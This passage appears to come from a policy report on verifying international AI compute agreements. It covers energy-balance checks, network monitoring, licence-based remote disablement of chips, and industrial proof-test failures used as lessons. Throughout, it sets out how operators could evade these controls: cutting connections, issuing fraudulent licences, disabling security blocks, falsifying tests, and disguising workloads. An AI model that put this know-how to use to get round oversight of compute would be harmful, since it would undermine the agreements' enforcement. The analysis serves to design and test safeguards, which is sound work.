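The unexplained 30 units is then about 2.4 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 7 in 1,000 streets where nobody cheats would show a gap that large. If the company knew the losses only to within 20 units, the combined error would be 21, and 79 in 1,000 would show such a gap. A company with thousands of streets would waste many visits on such streets.

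Taking more readings helps only a little, because averaging does not remove an error that repeats every month. Suppose the two metering errors vary randomly from month to month, but the company makes the same mistake about losses every time. Averaging 12 months of readings would reduce the combined error only from about 12 units to about 10, almost all of it from the mistake about losses.

The estimate of losses can also conceal theft. If the company based the estimate on last year's records, and the same customers were already stealing 30 units then, it would set expected losses at 70 and find nothing unexplained. The company should instead calculate losses from the length and condition of the cables, or measure them on a street it has thoroughly inspected.

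### What Malta's balance showed

Electricity supplied can be compared with electricity billed across the whole of Malta. The National Audit Office's *Smart and RF meters’ contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2021) gives the amount of electricity that Enemalta supplied each year but did not bill, excluding physical losses. The figures include mistaken readings and estimates as well as theft.

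| Year | Unbilled electricity, in millions of kilowatt-hours | Share of total supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 154 | 7.49% |
| 2012 | 200 | 9.25% |
| 2013 | 187 | 8.76% |
| 2014 | 111 | 5.20% |
| 2015 | 55 | 2.47% |
| 2016 | 18 | 0.78% |
| 2019 | 37 | 1.42% |

The unbilled amount rose by 46 million kilowatt-hours in 2012, the year the scheme reportedly took off. The 1,000 known meters probably account for only a small part of this rise. Malta supplied an average of about 8,100 kilowatt-hours per account that year, so even if 1,000 average customers had paid for none of their electricity, they would have added only about 8 million kilowatt-hours. In 2014, Enemalta itself thought people were stealing electricity through far more than 1,000 accounts.

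The unbilled share was already about 7.5 percent before the scheme began, and anyone who took that as normal would have seen only the further rise of 1.8 percentage points. The later figures show that most of the original 7.5 percent was avoidable too. The audit office attributes the improvement partly to a stricter policy on collecting revenue, so the end of the bribery does not explain all of it.

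Enemalta told the auditors in 2012 that its system compared total billed electricity with total generation and raised an alarm if they differed. But the company was still installing the system. By May 2012 it had connected only about 69,000 electricity meters to the central computers, and the full system was not due to start until the end of 2013. Such a comparison is also of little use unless someone is assigned to investigate the differences, and the auditors found that the billing company had not set up a unit to detect meter fraud and saw no need for statistical analysis of customers' data.

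MaltaToday reports that once Enemalta had a task force doing that job, 95 percent of tests on suspicious meters confirmed tampering. If only the 1,000 known meters out of about 200,000 had been altered, random inspections would have found tampering about once in 200 attempts. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from the company's own announcement and the task force may have used clues other than the balance.

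The 95 percent also doesn't measure sensitivity, because it leaves out altered meters that nobody suspected. If 5,000 meters had been altered, the company would have found only a fifth of them. If Puerto Rico's utility chose the meters for its spot check at random, the 10 percent estimates the share of all its meters that had been altered.

### Eskom and the credit nobody bought

In South Africa, the weak point was the system that issued credit. Many customers of Eskom, the state electricity company, prepay by buying a code, called a token, and entering it into the meter, which adds the credit. Eskom's online vending system generates the tokens and distributes them through approved agents.

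In December 2024 Eskom disclosed that people had used this system to generate fraudulent tokens. Polity (2025), a South African news site, reports that employees with privileged access did so on a large scale. Nobody had to alter a meter, because the meters accepted the fraudulent tokens as if customers had bought them.

The auditors could not determine how many fraudulent tokens there were. The Parliament of South Africa (2025) blamed weak controls for this, and BusinessTech's *Eskom’s massive prepaid blunder* (2025) reports that the Auditor-General found a major breakdown in those controls. Eskom could still estimate its overall loss from theft of all kinds, which it put at 13.9 billion kilowatt-hours in its 2024 financial year (Ndlovu, 2024, *Probe into massive prepaid fraud scheme at Eskom*). That total does not show how much of the loss came from fraudulent tokens.

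An ordinary energy balance can miss this kind of fraud. Suppose a street receives 1,000 units of electricity, its meters correctly record 960, and 40 are lost as heat. The balance accounts for every unit. But if Eskom sold only 930 units of credit, customers used 30 that nobody paid for. To find them, Eskom has to compare what the meters recorded with what it sold.

Eskom (2025) says it suspended the implicated employees, restricted access to the vending system, brought in an outside IT firm and began acquiring a replacement system. In January 2026 it said there had been no new breaches, according to SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026). But Eskom still can't tell how many of the old tokens were created or how many have already been used, Mawson (2026) reports in *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*. Eskom expects the unused ones to keep causing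 losses.

Connected meters let Eskom detect the use of both valid and illicit tokens. Mawson reports that Eskom planned to install 800,000 smart meters in its 2026 financial year and fell 24 percent short. Its losses from theft, tampering and illicit tokens were 6.6 billion rand that year, down from 7.1 billion the year before.

An AI chip that runs on allowances would be exposed to the same fraud. An employee of the issuer could sign extra allowances, and every chip would still count its use correctly and report that it had stayed within its limit. The verifier would need its own numbered record of each allowance issued, which the issuer's staff could not edit, and each chip's report of the allowances it had accepted. An allowance that appeared only in a chip's report would reveal the fraud. Allowances should also expire soon after issue, to avoid the unknown stock of credit that the breach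 at Eskom left behind.

### From a street to a data hall

A similar balance could test an AI operator's declaration of how much computing it did. The upstream measurement would be the electricity entering the data hall, read from the electricity company's meter or one the verifier installed. The verifier would compare this with the energy the declared work should have needed, plus the energy used for cooling and other equipment.

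Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power and that large training runs draw a lot of it for long periods. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Petrie and Aarne think power readings are hard to falsify without physical modifications, and suggest using them to check other measurements. They mention a prototype guarantee device that already measures power at high resolution.

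The power reading from the H100's own counters wouldn't be an independent check, because it comes from the same device as the count of operations. The verifier would also have to find every source of electricity in the building, including generators and batteries. The operator owns the wiring in a data hall, unlike in a street, where the electricity company owns it and knows where it goes.

Suppose a verifier draws up this balance for a hall over a few days:

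- electricity entering the hall: 1,000 megawatt-hours
- energy that the declared computation should have needed: 770
- cooling, power conversion and other equipment: 200
- unexplained: 30

The gap is 3 percent, the same as in the street. But suppose the verifier's prediction of the energy needed for the declared work has a standard error of 10 percent, or 77 megawatt-hours. If the standard errors of the other two figures are 5 and 20 megawatt-hours, the combined error is about 80. Even with an honest operator, the gap would be at least 30 megawatt-hours about 35 percent of the time, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from it.

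If the prediction and a separate meter on the cooling and other equipment were each accurate to 1 percent, the combined error would fall to about 9. A gap of 30 would then be very suspicious, since an honest operator would show a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 checks.

An agreement with a threshold of 10^24 operations would need even more accuracy, because 10^24 operations is only about 0.3 percent of what a site with 10,000 chips can perform in a year. The table below is for a verifier that investigates any gap of three standard errors or more, and for chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

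| Combined standard error, as a share of the site's energy | Gap that prompts an investigation | Equivalent number of chips, out of 10,000 | Time for those chips to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1% | 3% | 300 | 39 days |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 30 | 386 days |

Even these figures slightly overstate the verifier's ability to detect a gap, because random error would push a gap of exactly this size below the threshold half the time. At a site with 100,000 chips, each percentage would represent ten times as many chips, and each time would be a tenth as long.

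In its best year, Malta still had 0.78 percent of its electricity unbilled, even after a long campaign against theft and with supply and billing measured in the same unit. That was a very good result for an electricity company because it can absorb a small loss. Under a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 operations, leaving the same percentage of computation unaccounted for would be too much at a site with 10,000 chips and far too much at one with 100,000.

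### What researchers have measured

Published research falls far short of this standard. In April 2026 Ansari reported that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Detecting that training took place is also easier than estimating how much took place.

Researchers have made more progress with classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs by type. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data on power consumption, network traffic, and chip and memory use. The users in those settings had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who do. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads a training run across several cloud companies.

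Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms if undeclared training were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training, and the classifier labels 95 percent of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16 percent of the flagged jobs would be undeclared training. A verifier could use such a classifier to choose which jobs to ask about, but shouldn't accuse anyone based on its output.

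### Why energy is a poor measure of computation

The comparison with household electricity fails mainly because the units differ. A street's supply and its customers' use are both measured in kilowatt-hours, but a data hall's supply is measured in energy while its operator declares the number of operations performed. To compare the two, the verifier has to know how much energy each operation takes, which varies with the workload.

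One reason is that the energy used per operation depends on the precision of the numbers. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's top speed as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit integers. That is about twice its speed with the 16-bit numbers common in training, for roughly the same power. The chip also uses power while it waits for data, so a badly organised program needs more energy per operation than a well-organised one.

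Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations. At one trillionth of a joule per operation, the chips would use about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. At two trillionths, they would use 5.6 million. A verifier who measured 5.6 million could not tell whether the chips had done the declared work at the higher energy per operation or twice that work at the lower one.

The verifier needs a better estimate of the energy that the declared work requires. More accurate electricity meters would not solve this, since good commercial ones already measure to within a few tenths of a percent. One way to improve the estimate is to rerun some of the work. Petrie and Aarne describe a logging system in which the hardware stores digests of a chip's memory at random times. The developer later gives auditors the full contents of memory, with the code and data that explain how one state led to the next. An auditor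 could rerun the work between two of these states on a chip of the same model and measure the energy it used. This would require the developer to share a good deal of information with the auditor, who would have to sample enough stretches of work to represent the whole run.

Energy is more useful for setting an upper limit. If no chip at a site can perform an operation for less than one trillionth of a joule, 10^24 operations require at least 278,000 kilowatt-hours. A server room that draws 10 kilowatts uses about 88,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, so it could not reach the threshold in that time even if its chips were three times as efficient as the verifier believed. The verifier could rule out such sites from their electricity bills alone, provided it had found all their sources of power. The limit doesn't help with a large data centre, because a hall drawing 10 megawatts uses 278,000 kilowatt-hours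 in about 28 hours.

Separate meters for each rack of chips would help in some cases. If an operator declared a rack idle and it drew full power, the verifier would see the discrepancy at once, even though that rack might draw less than 1 percent of the hall's power. But if the undeclared work were spread evenly over all the racks, the percentage gap for each rack would be as small as the gap for the whole hall.

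### What network traffic adds

Network measurements can show how chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single chip in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of most AI work. The flow of data between chips shows much more about the overall task. For example, if an operator declares that a group of chips is serving many separate customers, the operator would need to explain steady heavy traffic among all of them.

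The verifier would have to measure this traffic inside the hall, because most of it never reaches the outside line. That means placing equipment on the operator's network, or relying on network cards and switches that the operator can't alter. The verifier could measure the volume of data without reading it, so the operator could keep the contents encrypted, but the verifier would then know less about what the chips were doing.

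Low traffic is becoming weaker evidence that no training is taking place. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines in different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These methods reduce how much data the chips have to exchange, but training still takes energy, so a verifier should measure both traffic and energy use.

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several independent measurements, and a blind trial could test how much this helps. A cooperative cloud company could run a known amount of undeclared work on some days and none on others, while analysts who didn't know the schedule tried to identify those days from power and traffic alone. The results would show how often the analysts raised false alarms and how often they detected undisguised work. A second team would then need to try disguising the work to test whether the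 analysts could still detect it.

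## Check that remote disablement would work when it is needed

If a verifier finds undeclared computing, an agreement may allow it to stop the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that could include remotely or automatically shutting down any large cluster that exceeds an agreed limit. The verifier can compare a usage meter's daily readings with other evidence, but an off-switch may go unused for years, so the verifier has to judge from tests alone whether it would work when needed.

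### Commands, licences and Petrie's blocks

With the simplest off-switch, a controller sends the chip a signed message, and the chip checks the signature and stops. But the message has to travel over the operator's network, and smuggled chips may have no connection. Petrie (2025) concludes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

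A chip with an operating licence runs only while the licence is valid, so the controller can stop the chip by letting the licence expire. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features that a customer has paid for. Another version, region locking, disables a chip if nobody can verify its location.

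If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has only one check to defeat. Petrie's design uses the same thousands of scattered security blocks as the metering proposal, and each block makes its own check:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
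4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block controls lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. The blocks in the main design hold no secret that an attacker could extract. Attackers usually need to find only one weakness in a computer system, but Petrie argues that this design reverses the situation, because someone who wanted to run an unlicensed chip would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie mainly considers a covert project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and resisting a state is a more ambitious goal.

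Thousands of blocks give much less protection against a mistake they all share, or a change someone made at the factory. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different block designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography, and cutting up a sample of finished chips to compare them with the approved layout.

### Blocked signals and accidental stops

The table compares what happens to chips under the two arrangements when something goes wrong.

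| What goes wrong | Chips that stop on command | Chips that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cuts the connection | They keep running | They stop when the allowance runs out |
| The connection fails by accident | They keep running | They stop when the allowance runs out |
| The controller loses every copy of its signing key | Nobody can stop them remotely | They stop for good |
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop them | The thief can keep them running |

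A licence is safer against a blocked signal because an operator who cuts the connection gains only a little time before the chips stop. However, accidental disconnections will sometimes stop an honest operator's chips too.

Longer licences make accidental stops rarer but delay deliberate ones. A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations a day. If the controller decides to stop renewing just after issuing a one-day licence, the site can still perform that many, which is slightly below the strict threshold of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. After a seven-day licence it can perform about 6 × 10^24, and after a 30-day licence about 2.6 × 10^25, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole training run. Running the chips slowly would not increase these totals, because Petrie's allowances are measured in operations, not days.

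Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device as a backup. But allowances return to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a site that lost both power and its network connection could not restart until new licences arrived.

Losing the signing key would be far worse, because the matching public key is part of the chip's circuits and the authoriser could not replace it on chips already in use. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. An insider who issued improper licences, like the Eskom employees who created electricity tokens, would not need to steal the key.

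The blocks can also fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a fault that halts its circuit, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of such a fault each year, and an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie expects chipmakers to control this risk with the methods they use for other circuits, but nobody will know the real fault rate until someone manufactures the blocks.

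RAND's fallback to 1 percent of full speed would make accidental stops less harmful, since engineers could still run diagnostics and save their work. But 10,000 chips running at that speed could still reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days, so a verifier could accept the fallback during a brief dispute but not a long one.

### Why renewals are not tests

A successful renewal shows that a chip accepts a valid licence, but not that it would stop working without one. A chip that had stopped checking its licences would still renew them normally, so even ten years of perfect renewal records would be no evidence that remote disablement works. Testing this requires withholding a licence and seeing whether the chip stops working.

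Engineers in the oil, chemical and nuclear industries have long faced this problem, because their shutdown systems may also sit idle for years. They run periodic "proof tests" to check whether a safety device would work when needed. Official investigations describe in detail how some of these arrangements failed, but they can't show how often such failures happen, because investigators mostly study accidents and scandals. The companies also had a strong interest in avoiding explosions, whereas an AI operator might want remote disablement to fail.

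### Buncefield: a switch that testing disabled

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two protections against overfilling Tank 912, a petrol tank. A gauge measured the petrol level and displayed it in the control room. A separate high-level switch was supposed to sound an alarm and close the valves on incoming pipelines if the petrol rose too far. Early on 11 December 2005 the gauge stuck, the switch did nothing, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

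The switch was less than 18 months old, and workers had tested it periodically. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major industrial hazards, explains what went wrong. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever. Afterwards a padlock had to hold the lever horizontal, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped any lower. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought that the padlock only prevented tampering, and they left it off. A technician could therefore test a working switch, honestly record a pass, and leave the switch disabled.

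The investigators also found that the emergency stop button shown on the control-room screens had never been connected. Some supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, but the operations manager did not know how often it was failing. Independent auditors had checked whether the site had safety systems, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked.

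Responsibility was spread thinly across several companies. The legal operator was a joint venture between Total and Chevron that had a board but no employees. Total's staff ran the site and relied on Motherwell, which relied on TAV. In 2010 a court fined five companies. It fined Total £2.6 million and the makers and installers of the switch only £1,000 each.

TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below level. This is a much better remedy than a reminder about the padlock, because it removes the dangerous position. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for systematic assessments of how reliable such protection has to be, and for high-integrity systems to prevent spills. In 2009, a joint group of regulators and companies set new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown,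 according to *Buncefield 20 years on* by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

An AI chip should have the equivalent of TAV's pin. If technicians need a test mode that suspends licence checks, the mode should end automatically when the chip restarts, so nobody has to remember to switch it off.

### Sterigenics and Formosa: overrides

Two American explosions in 2004 followed a different pattern, in which the protection worked until someone overrode it.

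At a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, an interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action) kept a chemical reactor's bottom valve closed while the reactor was under pressure. Workers could bypass it in an emergency. The rules required a supervisor's permission but not the supervisor's presence, and anyone could physically use the bypass. On 23 April a worker who was cleaning one reactor probably went to another by mistake, found that its valve would not open, and bypassed the interlock. The reactor's flammable contents escaped and exploded, killing five people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs these events from valve positions and interviews, because the worker was among the dead.

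The bypass gave no signal when someone used it, so the other workers probably thought a valve had failed. They stayed to control the leak when they should have left. The factory had already had two warnings. In 1992, under its previous owner, a safety review recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the override require a supervisor's key. In February 2004, about two months before the explosion, a worker used the same bypass without permission and caused a smaller leak. Managers set a deadline of 1 April for a new design, but they were still discussing it when the factory exploded three weeks after that date.

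Sterigenics, a company that sterilises medical products, controlled more tightly who could override its safeguards. At its plant in Ontario, California, a computer made sure that repeated "gas washes" removed an explosive gas from each chamber before the door opened. Only someone with a manager's password could skip the washes. On 19 August, two technicians who were testing an empty chamber asked to skip them. The maintenance supervisor agreed and told one of them the password. About 50 pounds of gas remained in the chamber, and when the technician opened the door, some of it reached an open flame. The explosion injured four people and disrupted the plant for nine months.

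The supervisor had the authority to make this decision but did not understand the danger. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), the technicians and the supervisor believed that the gas washes only removed gas absorbed by the products, so an empty chamber would not need them. No instrument could show that they were wrong, because the chamber's sensors measured pressure, not the amount of explosive gas. The Board recommended live gas measurements connected to alarms or interlocks, and training for everyone whose password could change the process.

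Formosa's other American plants introduced stricter rules for bypassing safeguards after the Illiopolis explosion. A manager had to sign a written permit for each bypass, staff had to identify another safeguard to use in the meantime, and someone had to reconsider the bypass every 24 hours.

### Three Mile Island and TEPCO: false test results

Staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania falsified tests for leaks of reactor coolant. Operators had to shut down the reactor within 24 hours if more than one gallon a minute was leaking from an unidentified source. They measured the leak themselves, at least once every 72 hours while the reactor was running steadily, so their own test determined whether it could keep running.

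Hayes (1984) reports in *Alleged Falsification of Leak Rate Surveillance Test Data*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigation, that at least four operators admitted deliberately falsifying test results at Three Mile Island's second reactor. Operators also said that they routinely threw away failing results and that their immediate supervisors knew. Four supervisors denied any part in falsifying tests but showed that they knew about the discarded results. According to *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, a page by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the grand jury found falsification from October 1978 to 28 March 1979, the day of the plant's accident.

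Discarding results can ruin a test even if nobody falsifies a measurement. Suppose a reactor is leaking too much and each test has an 80 percent chance of showing it. If the operators test up to ten times and discard any failures that come before a pass, the leak will appear in the records only if the reactor fails all ten tests. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single test.

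The plant's rules required it to keep records of every leak test for five years, but only the people who ran a test knew it had taken place. A verifier can avoid this weakness by starting each test itself, because it then has its own record of the request and can ask for the result even if it is unfavorable to the operator.

Harold Hartman, a former operator, revealed the falsification to the Commission in May 1979. Commission staff interviewed him twice more that year but did not investigate further until March 1980, when they learned that the allegations were about to become public. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six others. The ABA Journal's *Guilty plea in Three Mile Island disaster* gives the date of the pleas as 29 February 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *TMI Cites 17 for Disaster* reports that the plant's owners and operator disciplined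 17 people but dismissed none of them.

In a similar scandal in Japan, the nuclear regulator announced in August 2002 that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. An inspector who had worked for General Electric, TEPCO's contractor, had written to the government two years earlier. Later in 2002, investigators found that TEPCO had also falsified leak tests at a Fukushima Daiichi reactor in 1991 and 1992. The tests were on the reactor's containment, the structure that should hold back radioactive gas in an accident. The regulator ordered the reactor to close for a year. A change in the law then required the company to carry out its own inspections and submit them to outside review.

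In both countries the test records looked acceptable, and an insider had to explain why they were wrong. Both regulators were also slow to act, taking about ten months in Hartman's case and two years in TEPCO's. A verifier of AI chips should give the operator's staff a way to report false tests without going through their employer, and decide in advance who will investigate their reports.

### What a false test does to reliability

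Safety engineers use a simple formula to estimate the chance that an idle device will fail when someone needs it. They assume that hidden faults occur at random, and that each one remains until the next test finds it. If a fault occurs between two tests, it will on average have been present for half the interval by the time of the second test. This gives:

- average failure probability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

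Take a device that develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once every 50 years. With a real test every year:

- 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01

If staff falsify the test every year for ten years, the real interval is ten years:

- 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.1

The device is now ten times as likely to fail when needed, but the records contain ten passes in either case. (The formula is an approximation, and the exact figure for ten years is about 0.094.) These figures are averages, and the chance of a hidden fault reaches about 18 percent by the end of the tenth year.

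A test that covers only part of the device has a similar effect. Suppose the annual test can find 70 percent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the device after ten years. The average failure probability is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.037, nearly four times the figure for a complete test. An AI chip test would be incomplete in this way if it checked the licence software but never let the chip stop.

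The formula can't describe what happened at Buncefield, because it assumes that a test leaves the device working. If each test disables the switch, testing more often won't help.

Deliberate bypass can be much worse than random failure. If staff bypass the device 5 percent of the time, at moments unrelated to any emergency, the failure probability rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). But an operator who plans to break an agreement knows when the verifier is likely to want the chips to stop, and could leave the off-switch alone for years and disable it only then. Failure rates measured on chips that nobody has tampered with would not predict this.

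Even a failure probability of 0.01 may be too high for a large fleet. On average, 100 of every 10,000 chips would keep working after their licences ended, and an operator could gather those chips and continue using them. Petrie's blocks should be much more reliable against random faults, since most of the blocks on a chip would have to fail at once, but they could still fail from a shared cause. Engineers often assume that a few percent of faults affect every copy of a part. If that share were 5 percent, the failure probability would fall from 0.01 to 0.0005, but a shared fault could leave the whole fleet running instead of just 100 chips.

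### Rules for bypasses

Chemical and oil companies now follow an international standard for automatic shutdown systems, IEC 61511. Technicians need to bypass these systems for tests and repairs, so the standard allows bypasses but requires the company to control who can use them, limit how long they last, protect the plant by other means in the meantime, and log each one. It also requires written procedures for proof tests of the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve that closes, and records of who carried out each test and what they found.

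The standard is less strict about who does the testing. A company's own technicians can usually carry out the routine proof tests. When the company reviews how the whole system performs in operation, the review team must include at least one senior person who does not operate or maintain it. That is reasonable for a company that wants its shutdown system to work, but for AI chips, people independent of the operator should carry out both the tests and the review.

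AI operators would also need some exemptions, for example to repair a faulty machine or to keep a hospital's service running during a network failure. The verifier could grant each exemption as a special licence for named chips with a fixed end date, so that it would expire without anyone having to revoke it. The verifier's record of these licences would serve as the log. The verifier should also limit how many chips are exempt at any time, because if 2 percent of a fleet is exempt, at least 2 percent will keep running when the verifier tries to stop the fleet.

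Emergency exemptions are the most difficult, because slow approval could do harm. Formosa's factory required a supervisor to approve each bypass but not to be present, because the supervisor might not be able to come quickly. A better arrangement would give the operator a small reserve of emergency licences that it could use at once. Using one would require sending the verifier an immediate notice, which the chip could store and send later if the network was down. The verifier should count the reserve as part of the operator's permitted computing, because the operator might use it when there was no emergency.

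### A proof test for a chip

Petrie's design would be convenient to test, because restarting a chip sets its allowances to zero. An inspector would not have to wait for a licence to expire. A complete test could run as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a chip and records that the test has begun.
2. The operator moves the chip's work elsewhere, and the inspector watches the chip restart.
3. The inspector gives the chip a standard task before any licence arrives, and checks that it produces no correct results.
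4. The verifier issues a licence, and the inspector checks that the same task now works.
5. The inspector restarts the chip once more and checks that it stops again.

The fourth step is necessary because a broken or unplugged chip would also pass the third. The fifth guards against the failure at Buncefield, where the test left the switch disabled. Throughout the test, the inspector should use equipment that the verifier supplies, because a message from the operator's software that the chip has stopped is no more reliable than the stop button on Buncefield's screens.

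Such tests would take little of the operator's computing time. If each chip were out of use for one hour a year, the fleet would lose about 0.01 percent of its capacity. By contrast, testing an industrial shutdown system can mean stopping a whole plant, which gives managers a strong reason to postpone the test. The inspectors' time would be a larger expense than the lost computing time. Tests would also have to avoid interrupting long training runs, because stopping one chip may delay thousands of others working on the same task.

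Passing the test would show only that the chip's off-switch worked that day. The operator might still be able to disable the switch later, so the verifier would also need a way to detect tampering, such as seals or an enclosure that erases the chip's key if breached.

### The kill-switch dispute

Many people object more to an off-switch that works than to one that doesn't, because whoever controls a working one could stop another country's hospitals, banks and laboratories, or threaten to. Ansari considers the main objection political, because remote disablement creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would not accept.

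China raised this objection publicly on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Reber accepted that a phone owner may want to wipe a lost phone remotely, but distinguished an optional feature that the owner controls from a permanent one outside the owner's control.

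NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but China could not confirm it by using the chips, because a chip with an unused hidden off-switch behaves exactly like a chip without one. China had to rely on the manufacturer's word, just as a foreign verifier would if NVIDIA promised that an off-switch worked. Publishing the design and letting both sides examine sample chips would help establish whether an off-switch exists and whether it works.

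Reber's argument about hackers is strong against a stop command, since anyone who stole the signing key could shut down every chip. It is weaker against licences, because a stolen key would let the thief keep chips running but not stop them. However, an attacker who destroyed the licensing keys, or kept the renewal service offline for long enough, could stop every chip that depended on it. Petrie lists preventing misuse of the blocks against legitimate users as a security goal, alongside preventing unlicensed use.

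One answer is to divide the authority among several parties. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the licensing keys, and Ansari describes proposals that require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. The choice between "all" and "a majority" matters because if every government must approve each licence, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing.

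The table shows the choice for five governments, assuming that each has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign a given renewal and a 1 percent chance that its key has been stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Chance that a renewal fails by accident | Chance that stolen keys are enough to issue a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | All five together | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
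| 3 of 5 | Any three | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | Any one | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

Three signatures out of five is a sensible compromise on these figures, but governments do not act independently. If three of the five are close allies, they can stop the other two countries' chips whenever they agree to. A country that breaks the agreement can also keep its own chips running if two allies sign with it. The parties could reduce that problem by excluding a country from votes on its own licences, though it would then have less reason to join.

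Divided authority also fails if the parties do not keep their keys apart. After the Illiopolis explosion, another Formosa plant, in Delaware City, had two locks on each reactor's bottom valve. A cleaning worker held one key and a control-room worker held the other. But plant policy called for the control-room worker to hand over the second key without leaving the control room. In May 2005 a cleaning worker who had both keys went to the wrong reactor, unlocked the valve and released about 2,500 pounds of the same flammable chemical. Governments that let one technical agency store all their signing keys would have the same weakness.

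Ansari reports that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail. Unsolved questions include who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one does not reply in time. A government that has lost its connection cannot object if silence counts as approval, but a failed connection can help stop the chips if silence counts as refusal.

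## Add independent checks and decide how many chips to examine

A proof test covers only the chip that the inspector restarts. The verifier also needs evidence about the thousands of other chips, and about alterations that a restart wouldn't reveal. The operator must not be able to control this evidence, and the verifier has to calculate how much of it is enough.

### Location by signal delay

Timing a signal is the independent check closest to wide use. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, measures the time T between sending the chip a challenge and receiving its signed reply. If the chip is at a distance d, the signal has travelled at least 2 × d in that time, at no more than the speed of light, c. Therefore:

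- 2 × d ≤ c × T
- d ≤ c × T ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. An official can rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland without trusting anyone at the data centre, as long as the attestation key is still inside the chip.

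Every reply sets a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, so the verifier can send 20 challenges and use the fastest reply. If a busy network delays 19 of the replies, the other one still gives a limit of 900 kilometres. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near, but network delays make a slow reply only weak evidence that it is far away.

The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds to the measured delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the upper limit on the chip's distance grows by 750 kilometres. The verifier can safely subtract this only if it knows that nothing could produce the signature faster. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the best accuracy anyone can expect is about 20 miles. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so such accuracy would require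 a nearby landmark and very precise timing.

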